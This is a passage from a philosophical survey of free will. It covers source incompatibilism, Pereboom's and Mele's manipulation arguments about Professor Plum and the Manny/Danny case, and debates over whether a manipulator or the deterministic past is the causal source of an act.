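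Sartorio argues that we can tell from an action's actual causes whether the person was responding to reasons, even though this seems to depend on what they would have done in other circumstances. The argument relies on absences being causes. Suppose two people take a drug, and only one is addicted. The addict takes it because of a craving that would have overridden almost any reason to stop. The other takes it partly because there is no strong reason not to, such as a child in the next room who needs help. The absence of such reasons helps cause the second person's action, but not the addict's.

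Anyone who, like David Armstrong, denies that absences are genuine causes will find this hard to accept. A critic could also say that the absence counts as a cause only because the second person would have refrained if there had been a reason to, so counterfactuals still matter. Sartorio can agree but maintain that counterfactuals matter to freedom only by helping to settle what the actual causes were.

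Source incompatibilists agree that we should look at the actual causes, but they reach the opposite conclusion. They can grant that Maya's decision caused her hand to go up but say this is not enough, because the causes of her decision lead back to events before her birth. They believe people act freely only if they are the ultimate source of at least some of their choices. Roderick Chisholm compared each of us, when we act, to "a prime mover unmoved", meaning that we cause things to happen without anything causing us to do so.

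A common reply is that indeterminism would not help. If nothing guaranteed Maya's decision, she may have had no more control over it than over a roulette wheel spinning in her brain. Robert Kane answers that reasons can cause a decision without guaranteeing it, and Anscombe thought causes often work this way. But the reasons presumably have earlier causes, so Kane's answer does not obviously make the agent an ultimate source either.

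Unlike the consequence argument, the argument about ultimate sources is about causes. It therefore assumes not only determinism but also that there is causation in a deterministic world, and that if one thing causes a second and the second causes a third, the first causes the third.

### Manipulated agents

Derk Pereboom has given the best-known defence of source incompatibilism, using four cases in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons:

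- In Case 1, neuroscientists control Plum's brain directly and make him reason selfishly just before he decides.
- In Case 2, neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life so that he often reasons selfishly.
- In Case 3, his family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
- In Case 4, Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world who grew up to reason selfishly.

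In every case Plum acts on desires that he endorses, and he can adjust his behaviour when he has different reasons. Compatibilists usually consider conditions like these enough for responsibility. Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible in Case 1 and that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make him responsible. If so, he is not responsible in Case 4 either. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible because each killing results from a deterministic process that began with factors beyond his control.

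Michael McKenna distinguishes the "hard-line" reply that a manipulated person is responsible from the "soft-line" reply that manipulation differs in a relevant way from ordinary determinism. *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* describes how Fischer combines the two. Fischer thinks Plum, the manipulated person, is responsible in Case 2, where the interference happened only at the start of his life, but not in Case 1, because the process that produced his decision was not his own.

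In Alfred Mele's similar argument, the manipulator acts before the person is born. A goddess, Diana, knows the laws and complete state of a deterministic world. She assembles a fertilised egg so that it will grow into a man, Manny, who finds a wallet thirty years later, deliberates and keeps the $500 inside. The life of an ordinary man, Danny, matches Manny's in every detail, except that his parents conceived him in the usual way. If Manny is not responsible and there is no relevant difference between the two men, Danny is not responsible either.

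The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we could also reason in the other direction. Danny meets all the ordinary conditions for responsibility, so if there is no relevant difference between them, Manny is responsible too. The argument gives us a reason to excuse Danny only if we are more confident that Manny is not responsible than that Danny is. Our reaction to Manny may also depend on the goddess and her plans, so it may be a poor guide to a world without her.

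### Whether the manipulator is the source

In 2017 Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias offered a soft-line reply based on Woodward's account of causation. *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, by Tierney and Glick, explains and criticises this reply. Danny's and Manny's decisions both caused them to keep the money, since each would have left it if he had decided to. But Deery and Nahmias say that only Danny's decision was the "causal source" of the theft, meaning the cause with the strongest connection to it. They judge this strength partly by the connection's stability, in Woodward's sense, and partly by its reliability. A connection is more reliable if, with the background held fixed, we can predict what happens to the effect under a wider range of changes to the cause.

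Suppose an exciting phone call from his sister would have distracted Danny from the wallet. If she had called, his decision-making would not have led to the theft, so the connection between the two is unstable. Manny's decision-making is no more stably connected to the theft, but Diana would have foreseen the call and arranged for his phone to be off. Her plan leads to the theft in more circumstances than anything in Manny's mind does, so she is the source. Nothing in Danny's past plays a similar role, because the theft's connection to any particular arrangement of particles thirty years earlier is very unstable, as it was for Kennedy's death.

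Studies of people's judgments by Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw, and by Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo, give the proposal some support. Participants tended to treat a manipulator as more of a cause than the person manipulated if the manipulator intended the outcome. The tendency was weaker or absent if the manipulator brought about the same behaviour without intending it.

Tierney and Glick object that one person's decision can be the more reliable cause while another's is the more stable. Suppose a mafia boss hires an assassin to poison an enemy. The assassin's decision is the more reliable cause because it can vary in more ways that affect the murder, such as the time and the method. The boss's decision is the more stable cause because the boss could hire somebody else if the assassin failed. If the source has to be best in both respects, neither person is the source, so on this account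 neither is responsible for the murder.

Deery and Nahmias could relax the requirement, but Tierney and Glick argue that every way of doing so creates a problem. If being best in either respect is enough, the boss and the assassin are both sources. But Manny's decision is as reliable a cause of the theft as Diana's, so he becomes a source too, and the difference between him and Danny disappears. If stability always takes priority, the source of a crash could be a pothole rather than the distracted driver who hit it, even though we would still blame the driver. If being a source comes in degrees, Manny and Danny should be equally responsible, because their decisions have equally strong connections to the theft.

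These objections damage the proposal because it makes one person's responsibility depend on whether someone else has a stronger connection to the act. As Kaiserman argued in the case of the two shooters, a killer should not become less responsible just because another person is also involved. The proposal identifies a real difference between Diana and the mere past, but it is less clear that this difference excuses Manny.

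Incompatibilists can also tell the story without a manipulator who has intentions. Pereboom suggested replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that comes into existence by chance and has the same effect on Plum. A machine without a plan would not adjust to a phone call, so its connection to the act would not be especially stable. Deery and Nahmias accept that the affected person could then be responsible. Anyone who thinks Plum is equally blameless in both versions will conclude that the stability of the neuroscientists' connection to the act does not explain why he is blameless.

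Torek's *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism* uses physics to distinguish Danny's case from Manny's. Only a microscopic description of everything within thirty light years could guarantee Danny's theft thirty years in advance. At that level, the laws Torek considers work in both directions in time, so if Danny had returned the wallet, the earlier microscopic state would have been different too. Like Hoefer, Torek denies that such a two-way connection is causation. If this is right, determinism alone does not show that Danny's decision had causes going back to before his birth, as the argument about ultimate sources requires. Diana is different because she is outside the physical world and would have ensured the theft however Manny's deliberations had gone.

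If Diana were also part of the physical world, she would need to store and process information about everything within thirty light years. In a separate paper, *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias argue that determinism does not make perfect prediction possible in a world with laws like ours. This counts against treating Diana as a realistic picture of determinism, but it does less to answer Pereboom's Case 4, which involves no predictor.

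Torek also gives an example that runs forwards in time. Alice leaves for work at exactly 8:00, and two weeks later a particular snowflake blows off an Antarctic ice shelf. If she had left a second earlier, a different snowflake would have blown off. In a deterministic world, her departure is tied to the snow's later movements, which she cannot control, but nobody would conclude that she cannot control when she leaves. Torek thinks connections to the microscopic past are equally weak evidence that we lack control. A source incompatibilist can reply that the past is different, because Alice's departure helped cause what happened to the snow, whereas nothing Danny did helped cause the state of the world before he was born.
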